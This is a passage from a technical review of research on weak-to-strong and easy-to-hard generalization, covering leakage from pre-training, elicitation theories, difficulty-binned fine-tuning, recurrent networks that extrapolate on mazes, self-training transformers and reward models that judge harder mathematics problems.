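where f is the student's predicted probability, f_weak is the supervisor's label, f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, and CE (cross-entropy) measures the mismatch between two predictions. The weight α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR went from about 25% to nearly 80%.

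This method relies heavily on the student's prior knowledge. It helps when the student's own predictions are more accurate than the labels, as they evidently were on these benchmarks. A student with no knowledge of the task would presumably become more confident in its guesses.

### Why Burns and colleagues thought their results might be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues warn that their models' pre-training data probably included many of the tasks, at least indirectly. One benchmark consists of simple science questions, and the web is full of similar questions with answers. The pre-training data therefore contained examples of people performing these tasks well. A superhuman model might instead acquire its most useful abilities through reinforcement learning, or as a by-product of predicting data, without training on examples of people using them. Such abilities might be harder to elicit.

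The models had seen a lot of good chess before the experiment began. Their pre-training data included records of chess games, and OpenAI had kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. These records contain the moves people played, which are not always the best ones, so the models had not necessarily seen solutions to the puzzles. Still, some large students that learned from very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning.

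The researchers also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt should work best when it resembles text the model expects to see. They had not tested this, but on many of the seven tasks they compared, five correctly labelled examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning for their largest models. If they are right, the easy-to-hard results obtained with prompts are the most inflated, although Hase and colleagues found similar SGR values with fine-tuning on three of their four question sets.

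Leakage doesn't guarantee that training on easy examples will work, however. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to chess puzzles rated below a cut-off, which ranged from 800 to 1300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The numerator of SGR for those puzzles is about zero or slightly negative, even though the pre-training data included a great deal of strong play.

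So a model can be trained on expert performance in pre-training and still not improve on the hardest problems when fine-tuned on easy ones. This may be because a chess puzzle requires calculating several moves ahead, and the models had to name a move without writing out the calculation. Training on good games doesn't necessarily teach a model to do this. The fine-tuning also shifted the models towards the kind of position found in easy puzzles.

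The three main tasks rank roughly as one would expect from leakage, since ordinary language questions are the most familiar from the web. But the tasks also differ in many other ways. For instance, people often disagree about which of two replies is better, so even human preference labels are noisy. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why the language and reward-modelling results differ.

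### Image models that had never seen a label

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tried to remove the leakage by using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two models pre-trained on pictures without labels, using a method called DINO, which mainly trains a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

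AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the students' internal features using these labels, then tested it on 10,000 other photographs. To measure the ceiling, they fitted a probe to the same features using correct labels.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student taught by AlexNet | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
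| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For the larger student, ViT-B/8, the calculation is

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%.

Both students clearly outperformed their supervisor. The better student gained more points, but its ceiling was much higher, so it recovered a smaller share of its gap.

This is good evidence against a strong version of the leakage objection, the claim that a student can outdo its supervisor only if it has already seen the task done well. Nobody had shown these students how to classify photographs. Burns and colleagues conclude that weak supervision can bring out latent knowledge.

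But the students already had much of the relevant knowledge. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of existing features, and when trained with correct labels, one using the larger student's features classified three-quarters of the photographs correctly. The network must therefore have separated most of the categories by itself. DINO's developers had also trained it on ImageNet's own pictures without the labels, so the students' training had included very similar images. AlexNet supplied the category names they lacked, with an average of 40 photographs for each name.

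Someone who has sorted unfamiliar shells into neat piles can learn the species' names from a guide who is often wrong, as long as the guide's mistakes are scattered, because the right name will still be the most common one for each pile. She would have much more trouble if two species looked identical to her and were in the same pile. The AlexNet experiment is like the first case. To resemble a task with missing knowledge, it would need categories that the students' features did not distinguish, and then the ceiling would also be low.

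The experiment also does not test easy-to-hard generalization directly. The 40,000 training photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs and were presumably no easier. People can label these pictures, so the students' latent knowledge was not superhuman. Unlike the language experiments, this one separates exposure to labels from exposure to pictures, and it suggests that exposure to pictures was enough here.

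### How much the supervisor teaches

On the elicitation view, the student's gains come from its own knowledge, but a weak supervisor may also have knowledge the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure both effects. It repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on 15 of the language benchmarks, pairing four small open models (one to three billion parameters) with three larger ones (seven to nine billion).

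Their main idea is that two models with similar accuracy can get different questions right. To measure how alike two models are, they use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor: the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 once the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the original correlation came from the accuracy gap.

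They then sorted the test questions by which model could answer them. To measure what the student could know by itself, they used a copy fine-tuned on correct labels, which they call the elicited model. On questions that the elicited model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues count this as elicitation, because the student can't have learned those answers from its supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got right and the elicited model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed from the supervisor.

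The two percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. On average, the supervisor answered 79.2% of questions correctly and the elicited model 86.3%. Goel and colleagues put the ceiling for a student that combined both models' knowledge at 89.2%. If this counts every question that at least one of the two got right, then only the elicited model was right on 10.0% of the questions, and only the supervisor on 2.9%. Correct answers in the two groups then contributed

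0.719 × 10.0 ≈ 7.2 points and 0.422 × 2.9 ≈ 1.2 points

to the student's total accuracy of 82.5%. Elicitation mattered about six times as much on this count.

Both figures probably include some answers that neither mechanism explains. The students got 75.1% of all questions right before any weak-to-strong training, so many of the answers in the elicitation group must have been right from the start. Each question in the other group had two possible answers, and the elicited model had chosen the wrong one. Fine-tuning the same model again with slightly different data would change some of its closest decisions, and every change in this group would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Comparing the student with a second elicited model would show how much of the 42.2% came from such changes. Goel and colleagues say that their results don't establish what caused the gains.

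Even so, the analysis shows that a student that beats its supervisor does not necessarily do so through elicitation alone. Less of this kind of teaching is possible in easy-to-hard experiments, because the labels contain no answers to hard questions. The labels in both designs are also unable to supply knowledge that both the student and the supervisor lack.

### A theory in which pre-training narrows the search

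Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a mathematical account of elicitation in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They study small artificial networks, so they can state exactly what the student knows beforehand.

In their model, an input such as a question with a proposed answer is a list x of d numbers. The correct score for the input is a sum of contributions from K tasks,

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x).

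Each θ is a direction in d-dimensional space, and θ · x measures how far the input x points in that direction. One can think of the direction as the feature a task depends on, such as politeness or correctness, and learning the task mostly means finding that direction.

The theorem assumes that pre-training has already taught the student an s-dimensional subspace V that contains the right direction θ for the task, but not θ itself. It also assumes that the weak supervisor has already learned θ nearly perfectly. The student generates the training inputs itself, and nearly all of them lie within V. The supervisor scores each one, and the student trains on a transformed version of that score.

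Under these assumptions, Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the student's units for the task will line up with θ after about s^(3/2) training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The full dimension d no longer matters. In their simulation, d was 1,024 and s was 128, and the task was one whose signal is particularly hard to detect. The orders of magnitude, leaving out constants, are:

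- s^(3/2) ≈ 1,400 steps for the student;
- d²s ≈ 130 million steps to train the weak supervisor, which starts within V but sees inputs from the whole space;
- d³ ≈ 1 billion steps for ordinary training that starts without knowing V.

After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training in the simulation, the student's well-initialized units had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Its units for a second task kept their alignment of about 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps and had pulled the units for the second task towards the wrong direction.

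The ordinary fine-tuning used inputs from the whole space, while the weak-to-strong training used inputs from V. Much of the advantage of weak-to-strong training comes from knowing V in advance, and some comes from the transformation of the scores, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

The theorem also doesn't establish the result Burns and colleagues observed, in which the student becomes better than its supervisor at the supervisor's task. It guarantees the student's alignment only up to a limit set by the supervisor's errors and the share of inputs outside V. The student in the theory is stronger because it learns the task while keeping abilities that the specialized supervisor never had. Awano and Suzuki leave out the training of the network's second layer, so they prove that the student finds the right feature but not that it gives the right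 scores.

### Dropping the assumption about pre-training

Suppose pre-training had identified the wrong subspace, so that part of θ lay outside V. Almost every training input lies inside V, where the part of θ outside V contributes nothing to θ · x, so the supervisor's scores for these inputs would depend only on the part inside. If θ were at right angles to V, θ · x would be zero for nearly every input, and an ideal supervisor would give all of those inputs the same score. The student could learn nothing from these labels, even though they were accurate.

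This is the theory's closest equivalent to missing knowledge, and the theorem doesn't cover it. If one drew inputs from the whole space instead, the student would have to find the direction from scratch, with something like the billion steps of ordinary training. That is possible in principle, but it would be teaching the student something new, and nothing in the theory gives reason to think a few labels would be enough.

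Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student with no pre-training in a similar model with a single task. The student starts with a random direction in d dimensions, whose alignment with the correct direction is only about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,024. They consider tasks whose signal doesn't show up in simple linear or quadratic trends, with the number of training examples growing in proportion to d. Adapting an earlier result, they show that the student then makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. It ends up worse than the weak supervisor, which they assume has at least some alignment with the correct direction.

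If pre-training puts the student close enough to the correct direction v*, the situation changes. Let w be the student's current direction, and L the loss that it minimizes by training on the weak labels. Yao and colleagues prove that within a certain region

⟨∇L(w), w − v*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖,

where μ measures the pull towards the truth and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can distort it. The right-hand side is positive as long as the distance ‖w − v*‖ is more than φ/μ. Training then moves the student closer to the truth, until it gets to about that distance and the supervisor's errors can stop further progress.

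They can guarantee this only in a tiny region. For three example functions, the student has to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction. Their simulations worked from up to about 50 degrees away, so the proof is probably much too cautious. But even 50 degrees is far closer than a random start, which in a space of many dimensions is almost always close to 90 degrees away.

These results don't prove that pre-training is always necessary, because the failure result depends on the task's difficulty and the limited number of examples. Yao and colleagues acknowledge other theories in which a student without pre-training beats its supervisor because of strong regularization (a penalty that keeps the student from fitting every mistake in the labels) or its architecture. They claim only that pre-training makes the effect reliable in language models.

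They support this claim with hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of two families of open language models. Early checkpoints failed to beat their weak supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly abrupt change between the two. Success also correlated with how clearly the models represented concepts as directions in their activations. This fits the idea that a model must already have useful features before weak labels can bring them out. But later checkpoints were also trained on more human answers to questions like the test questions, so the comparison cannot separate general features from leaked performance the way the DINO experiment did for images.

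## The view that generalization weakens as the difficulty gap grows

Training on easy questions might fail to bring out the knowledge a model needs for hard ones, even when the model gained that knowledge in pre-training. Kordi and colleagues tested this on ordinary benchmarks, whose subjects the web covers well. They fine-tuned seven models on questions of one difficulty level at a time. The models mostly improved on questions of similar difficulty, but often did worse than before on questions much harder or much easier than the training data. If this holds generally, easy labels become a poor substitute for hard ones well before a task goes beyond what the model knows.

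### How models' answers determine difficulty

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The test-takers here were between 4,354 and 5,870 language models, depending on the benchmark. Kordi and colleagues took their answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Rearranging their formula for the probability P of a correct answer gives

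ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β,

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. On a question with β = 1, a model with θ = 2 succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 73%, and a model with θ = 0 with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 27%. On a question with β = 3, the weaker model's chance falls to about 5%.

When every model answers every question, this version of the theory gives the same ranking as sorting questions by the share of models that get them wrong. Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with more parameters, including one for lucky guesses. They rejected these partly because the most complex version put questions that no model answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale.

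A random quarter of the models gave almost the same difficulty ranking of the questions as the full set (rank correlation of at least 0.998). Two newer models whose answers were not in the data also did worse in the harder bins. But a random quarter of a leaderboard contains the same kinds of model as the rest, so the matching rankings don't show that a very different model would find the same questions hard.

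Most human measures of difficulty correlated with this ranking at less than 0.3 in either direction. Question length reached 0.42 in BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (−0.28). Some correlations may be low because the questions varied little in human difficulty. The researchers used only the hardest official level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, so the number of reasoning steps was less likely to correlate with the ranking than it would be in the full collection.

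### Training on one level at a time

The ten bins for each benchmark run from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest).

| Benchmark | Content | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | about 1,200 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 525 |
| GSM8k | Arithmetic word problems | about 130 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | about 130 |
| ARC | School science | 117 |
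| MuSR | Puzzles in the form of long stories | about 75 |

The researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights on one bin, with five passes through the questions, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin, using models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each result is the model's accuracy on a test bin minus its accuracy on that bin before fine-tuning.

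On MMLU-Pro, the largest Qwen model did well on the neighbouring easy bins after training on bin 0, but its results worsened quickly from bin 5 upwards. Across the benchmarks, gains came mostly where the training and test bins were close in difficulty. As the gap grew, accuracy fell, eventually below its starting point.

Training on hard questions also generalized poorly to easy ones. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions. Some results did not fit the general pattern. On ARC, hardly any training bin changed accuracy on any test bin. On GSM8k, the Qwen models generalized moderately well across levels, while the Llama models showed no generalization for most bins.

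The MMLU-Pro results are the most precise. For accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points on an MMLU-Pro test bin of 1,200 questions and 4.6 points on an ARC bin of 117, so small differences on ARC could easily be due to chance.

The earlier *Easy2Hard-Bench* provides some independent support for the general pattern. It scored difficulty from the attempts of people or models, using item response theory and Glicko-2, a chess rating system. According to Kordi and colleagues, it also found that generalization was best when training and test questions were equally difficult.

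### Whether this contradicts the earlier results

Kordi and colleagues say their results challenge the claim that easy data can recover performance on hard tasks. They add that Hase and colleagues themselves saw generalization weaken at larger difficulty gaps.

The two studies measured different things. The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) compares easy data with hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare easy data with no training at all. Some invented accuracies on hard questions show how both results can hold:

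| Model | Before training | After easy data | After hard data | Change from easy data | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely shows what it knows | 40% | 58% | 60% | +18 | 90% |
| Already answers well | 59% | 58% | 60% | −1 | −100% |
| Loses accuracy in any fine-tuning | 60% | 55% | 55% | −5 | 100% |

The model that starts at 40% reaches 58% with easy data and 60% with hard data, so easy data recovers 18 of a possible 20 points. If its developers had already brought it to 59%, the same final accuracies would mean a one-point loss from easy data and an SGR of −100%, although easy data is two points worse than hard data in both cases. If fine-tuning does the same harm at every difficulty, easy data gives worse results than no training but the same results as hard data.

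Telling these cases apart requires knowing how well a model does on hard questions after training on other equally hard questions. Kordi and colleagues didn't measure this. They left out results where the training and test bins were the same, because a model trained on bin 9, for example, has already seen all its answers. The nearest substitute for training on bin 9 is training on bin 8. On MMLU-Pro, models did best near the difficulty they had trained on, which suggests that nearly-as-hard questions helped more than easy ones, so the disagreement with Hase and colleagues looks real there. On ARC, where Hase and colleagues had their most precise results, hardly anything helped, so SGR would be roughly zero divided by zero and the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

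Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to respond helpfully to requests, probably explains the ARC result. All seven models had already gone through it. They had learned to answer a question rather than follow it with another one, so more examples of answered questions could bring out little more. Llama-2-70b, by contrast, could solve few of the arithmetic problems without examples. But if there is nothing left to elicit, accuracy should stay about the same, so instruction tuning can't explain why models improved on nearby bins and got worse on distant ones.

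Some of the losses probably came from the fine-tuning itself. Kordi and colleagues made five passes through 117 ARC questions, or 585 training examples counting repeats, which is not far from the roughly 480 that gave Hase and colleagues good results. But Hase and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while Kordi and colleagues changed every weight in the model. Fine-tuning can easily do harm, as Kordi and colleagues found with MATH. When they trained on the solutions supplied with the problems, every model did significantly worse than before. The losses shrank when they substituted correct solutions written by a Qwen or Llama model. Since the problems were the same, the harm must have come mainly from how the supplied solutions were written.

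The MuSR bins may also have been too small for models to learn from. The researchers left two other benchmarks out of their main results because models showed no clear sign of learning from bins of fewer than 55 questions, and the MuSR bins were not much bigger.

General damage from fine-tuning should appear at every level of difficulty, though, so it would not explain why the losses grew with the gap. They may have grown because the bins differed in content as well as difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark as a whole, so the easy bins of BBH may contain mostly different tasks from the hard ones. Bin 0 includes a question on the value of "(not True) and True and False", which has only two possible answers. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so a question like this looks easier than an equally demanding one with ten options. A model trained on bin 0 may therefore adapt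 to one kind of question and do worse on distant bins because they contain other kinds.

Kordi and colleagues put more weight on how difficulty was measured. Human ratings hardly match the models' results, so third-grade questions will include some that are hard for models, and eighth-grade questions will include some that are easy for them. Hase and colleagues would then have trained and tested on sets that overlapped in difficulty for models, with a smaller gap than the school grades suggest. This is plausible, although one of the seven measures Hase and colleagues used did come from models.

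Even so, this point is a weaker objection to relying on easy labels than it might seem. A human supervisor labels the questions she can answer. If these cover most of the range of difficulty for models, her labels form a varied training set, and she has no reason to train only on the tenth that are easiest for models. It remains uncertain whether tasks that nobody can label would also be spread across that range, and benchmarks with human answers can't settle this.

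### Whether a high difficulty score means missing knowledge

The losses after fine-tuning are evidence against treating the hardest bins as questions whose answers models don't know, and the decline in performance as the edge of their knowledge. If a model gets 60% of a bin right before training on easy questions and 55% afterwards, it must have had the knowledge to answer at least some of the questions it newly got wrong, unless its earlier answers were lucky guesses. The same applies to the easy BBH questions that models got wrong after training on hard ones. In these cases, fine-tuning made the models worse at using knowledge they had.

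Several of the benchmarks also require little outside knowledge. MuSR, for example, consists of stories, some about 1,000 words long, that contain the clues the model needs. In one medium-difficulty story, the model has to decide which of three band members should sing and which should play, based on a description of their habits and talents.

A MATH problem in bin 8 concerns the average number of cards between two jokers in a shuffled deck. Each of the other 52 cards is equally likely to be above both jokers, between them or below them, so the answer is 52/3. Most people who know basic probability can follow this argument, but fewer would think of it.

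Another question, from the hardest bin of MMLU-Pro, is at high school level. It asks how many people a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of no more than 2.5%. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² ≈ 1,536.6,

so the smallest sufficient sample is 1,537. But 1,536 is also among the options, and a model that knows the formula could choose it by rounding down. Two models of about 70 billion parameters got this question wrong. The difficulty score can't show whether they lacked the formula or made a mistake in the last step.

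On GSM8k, difficulty rose with the number of reasoning steps, so many problems probably got high difficulty scores because they required long calculations. Length also affected the tests of the fine-tuned models, because Kordi and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model could have failed a long problem because it reached the limit before finishing. Training on short solutions might have raised its accuracy simply by making its answers shorter.

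Wrong labels seem to be a minor cause. A mislabelled question looks hard because models that answer it correctly get no credit. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8k they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the bin.

Some of the hardest questions surely involve missing knowledge, especially in MMLU-Pro, where the answer can depend on an obscure fact. But the same bins also contain questions that models fail for other reasons. The decline across bins is therefore evidence about how far fine-tuning carries over to different questions, but provides little evidence about what happens when a model lacks the required knowledge.

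### When the form of a problem changes

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* separates a change in difficulty from a change in form. Its main task is planning. In one problem, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, preparing the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5. The first two steps can happen at the same time, but the last must wait for both, so the shortest possible time is 30 + 5 = 35 minutes. In general, the answer is the total time of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

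The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary English, as a graph that listed the time for each step and the steps that come after it, and as a Python program whose output the model had to work out. The same procedure solves all three versions.

To test easy-to-hard generalization, researchers trained Qwen models on 802 small problems, each with at most 14 steps and links combined, and tested them on larger problems in the same form. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew, but three of the four training methods improved accuracy on the larger ones. The exception was fine-tuning on final answers without reasoning.

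This may help explain the results of Kordi and colleagues, who appear to have trained models on bare answers for multiple-choice questions. Hase and colleagues got good results with bare answers on school science questions, but those usually depend more on recall than on a long series of steps.

In separate experiments, models trained on problems of all sizes in one form were tested on all three forms. Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve performance on the English problems, and sometimes reduced it. Even when the gain was statistically significant, accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved in the form they had trained on. Larger models and models from the Llama and Olmo families had the same difficulty.

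A similar problem appeared in mathematics and physics. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 40.5% on mathematics problems in English after training on English versions, but only 24.0% after training on code versions. The corresponding physics scores were 47.5% and 28.0%.

The written solutions suggest what went wrong in planning. One problem, stated in English, is about buying headphones. The buyer spends 15 minutes finding out what is available, then reads reviews for 15 minutes and watches a video review for 10, which can be done at the same time. Adding the headphones to the cart takes 1 minute and entering card details takes 3, so the shortest total time is 15 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 34 minutes. After training only on graphs, the smallest Qwen model tended to add up all the times, which gives 44 instead. It had been trained to find the longest path in a graph but did not apply the same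 procedure to this problem.

Training on graphs was still useful once the model had some practice in English. After 40 training steps on graphs and then 40 in English, the model solved 78.2% of the English problems, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps in English alone. Training in English first and then on graphs gave only 43.1%. The model seems to have learned something about the procedure from graphs but needed further training to apply it in English. This makes the English version a new combination rather than a case of missing knowledge. But for someone who could label only the graph problems, the model would have been just as unhelpful as one that lacked the knowledge.

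Accuracy on individual problems was higher when a problem's structure closely matched some of the problems the model had mastered in training. These correlations were weak, at 0.15 to 0.30, but slightly stronger than those between accuracy and the number of similar problems.

If structural similarity matters this much, distant bins in Kordi and colleagues' study may differ in the kinds of problem they contain as well as in difficulty. A model that can solve a larger problem of a familiar kind may still fail when the kind changes.

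## The view that training on easy problems can build abilities the model lacked

Most of the experiments so far used pre-trained models, which may have had the tested abilities all along. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with an untrained network. If it learns to solve small problems and then solves larger ones, the training must have built the ability. Networks have done this with mazes and arithmetic. Researchers disagree much more about whether further training can also add abilities to pre-trained language models.

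### From small mazes to large ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained small networks on three tasks. In the simplest one, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and each position in the output shows whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). The input 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 therefore gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. If xᵢ is the input at position i and yᵢ the output, one rule is enough for the whole string:

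yᵢ = (yᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 2.

A longer string only requires more uses of the same rule.

An ordinary network passes an input once through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared such networks with recurrent ones, which pass the input repeatedly through a single block of four layers. A recurrent network can make ten passes in training and twenty in testing without new weights.

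After training on 32-bit strings, the recurrent networks solved 25–35% of 40-bit strings when they made no more passes than in training, and over 90% when they made extra passes. Ordinary networks with as many as 528 layers solved at most 53%, so depth alone was not enough. The recurrent network's successive outputs showed that it settled the early positions first and then moved down the string, much as a person would.

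The results on mazes were similar. Networks trained on small mazes (9 × 9) with 20 passes solved about half of the larger ones (13 × 13), and over 70% when given five extra passes.

Too many passes caused trouble, however. The networks often reached a good answer and then lost it, which Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes. First, they gave the network a fresh copy of the problem at every pass, so that it could not lose track of what it was solving. If φ is the network's working state, x the problem and r the repeated block, each pass computes

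φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁, x).

Second, they often ran the network for a random number of passes, then trained it to improve the partial solution it had reached. Behaviour that works only on a particular pass, such as the fifth, therefore gave no advantage in training.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, while the older design solved none. Information can travel at most about five positions along the string in one pass, so moving it from the first bit to the last takes around 100 passes. The networks needed about 200, although they never made more than 30 in training. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. They also solved 74 out of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, using about 2,000 passes, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

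Bansal and colleagues also erased the working state of a network that had already solved a maze, and the network solved it again. When they instead replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network still solved the original maze. This is good evidence that the networks had learned a procedure they could apply from any starting point.

### Why a larger maze is a special kind of hard

These networks had no pre-training, so neither contamination nor pre-training leakage can explain the results. They learned something new from the easy examples, and there was enough data to learn it from. Schwarzschild and colleagues used 10,000 strings of 32 bits, whose answers contain up to 320,000 bits of information, while the answers to ten multiple-choice questions contain at most 20 bits.

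But the small problems contained everything the networks needed for the large ones. A maze with 201 squares on each side is made of walls, paths and dead ends, just like a maze with nine. In the terms used earlier, the solutions are derivable answers, and the larger problems are harder because their derivations are longer. *DART* (2026), a more recent paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, describes two ways to make such problems harder: making them larger, or giving less information in the problem statement. A sudoku with fewer filled squares is harder in the second way, but it has the same rules.

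Suppose instead that mazes larger than 50 × 50 contained doors that open only after the solver has visited a key. A network trained on small mazes could not have learned about keys, and more passes wouldn't help. College chemistry differs from third-grade science partly because it requires knowledge that third-grade science doesn't include.

Chess is an intermediate case. The board stays the same size, and a hard puzzle may depend on an idea that does not appear in easy ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on harder ones. Extra passes helped, but the gains were modest compared with those on the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues' changes improved accuracy on somewhat harder puzzles by about four points, far less than on mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle's rating, which comes from people's attempts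 to solve it, may be a poor guide to how much computation it requires. Burns and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned language models on easy puzzles.

### Transformers that train on their own answers

Recurrent networks can make extra passes, but most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, extended their reach through repeated training. They used a small transformer with 14 million parameters and no pre-training. A transformer that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits can often add numbers of 17 digits, though not 100. The researchers used this small margin over and over:

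1. They trained the model on correctly labelled problems up to some level of difficulty.
2. They had the model answer new problems that were slightly harder.
3. In some tasks, they discarded answers that looked unreliable.
4. They trained the model on the remaining answers together with the earlier data, then returned to step 2 with harder problems.

After the first step, nobody gave the model any correct answers.

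| Task | Labelled problems | How the researchers filtered answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with digits in reverse order | Up to 16 digits | No filter | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | Up to 10 digits | No filter | Perfect beyond 120 digits |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | By length | Over 98% correct up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 × 5 digits | By length and agreement | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
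| Mazes with 30 junctions | Paths of up to 9 moves | By agreement | Paths of up to 30 moves |

When the digits are reversed, 58 + 67 = 125 becomes 85 + 76 = 521. The model can then compute each digit of the answer from two digits and a carry. In the ordinary order, it has to write the first digit before it has worked through the carries, so the number of digits it must consider at once grows with the length of the numbers.

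Errors can build up quickly, because each round trains on the previous round's answers. If accuracy fell by 2% in every round, about 30% of the original accuracy would be left after 60 rounds (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). Without a filter, performance on ordinary addition collapsed within a few rounds. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were usually too short, often because the model had left out a step, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest one in its batch.

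For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On five- and six-digit problems, the individual models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed this filter were right 93.3% of the time. Because there are many possible wrong answers to each problem, models that make unrelated mistakes seldom arrive at the same one.

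Neither filter contains the answer to any hard problem, but they rely on some human knowledge, for example that harder problems have longer answers and that a 6 × 5 multiplication is a small step up from 5 × 5. When Lee and colleagues increased the size of both numbers at once, the results were poor.

Filtering by agreement also works only when the models' mistakes are unrelated. If a notation's rule for carrying changed after the twentieth digit, models that had learned from shorter sums would all keep using the old rule and agree on the same wrong answers. The filter would keep these answers, and the models would train on them in later rounds. So this method can extend a rule the models learned from the labels, but it can't detect when a different rule applies.

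### Evaluators that learn from easier mathematics

Another approach is to train a model to judge solutions to easy problems, and then have it judge solutions to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with the competition problems in MATH, treating its difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They used the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model pre-trained on mathematical text.

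The researchers first fine-tuned one copy of the model to write solutions to easy problems. They then trained another copy on solutions to easy problems as a reward model, which scores each step by estimating the probability that it is correct. In one version of the experiment people labeled the individual steps, and in another an automatic method did.

The solution-writing model then produced many solutions to each test problem, easy or hard. The reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimates for the steps, and the researchers chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. If two solutions that end in 12 score 0.2 and 0.3, and one that ends in 15 scores 0.8, the method chooses 15, although a majority vote would choose 12.

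With up to 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter models reached 52.5% on a standard set of 500 test problems. A model of the same size, also trained on easy problems, reached at best 46.0% with a simple majority vote among 256 solutions.

Sun and colleagues found that the reward model's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems, and concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than models that write solutions. One plausible reason is that a hard problem may require an unusual sequence of steps, but each step can be as simple as a step in an easy problem, so someone who could never have found a proof can often check it line by line. But the larger advantage is not conclusive, because majority voting makes more mistakes on hard problems, leaving more for the reward model to correct.

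A reward model can also only choose among the solutions it is given. In a similar programming test, the larger model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single answer. This rose to 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory problems chose from 16 answers. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 18.3% of the problems, so that was the highest score any evaluator could have reached.

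To get past this limit, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model this way, with the reward model scoring its solutions to hard problems. Overall accuracy on the 500 test problems reached 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model that had trained on all levels. Separate figures for hard problems are less impressive:

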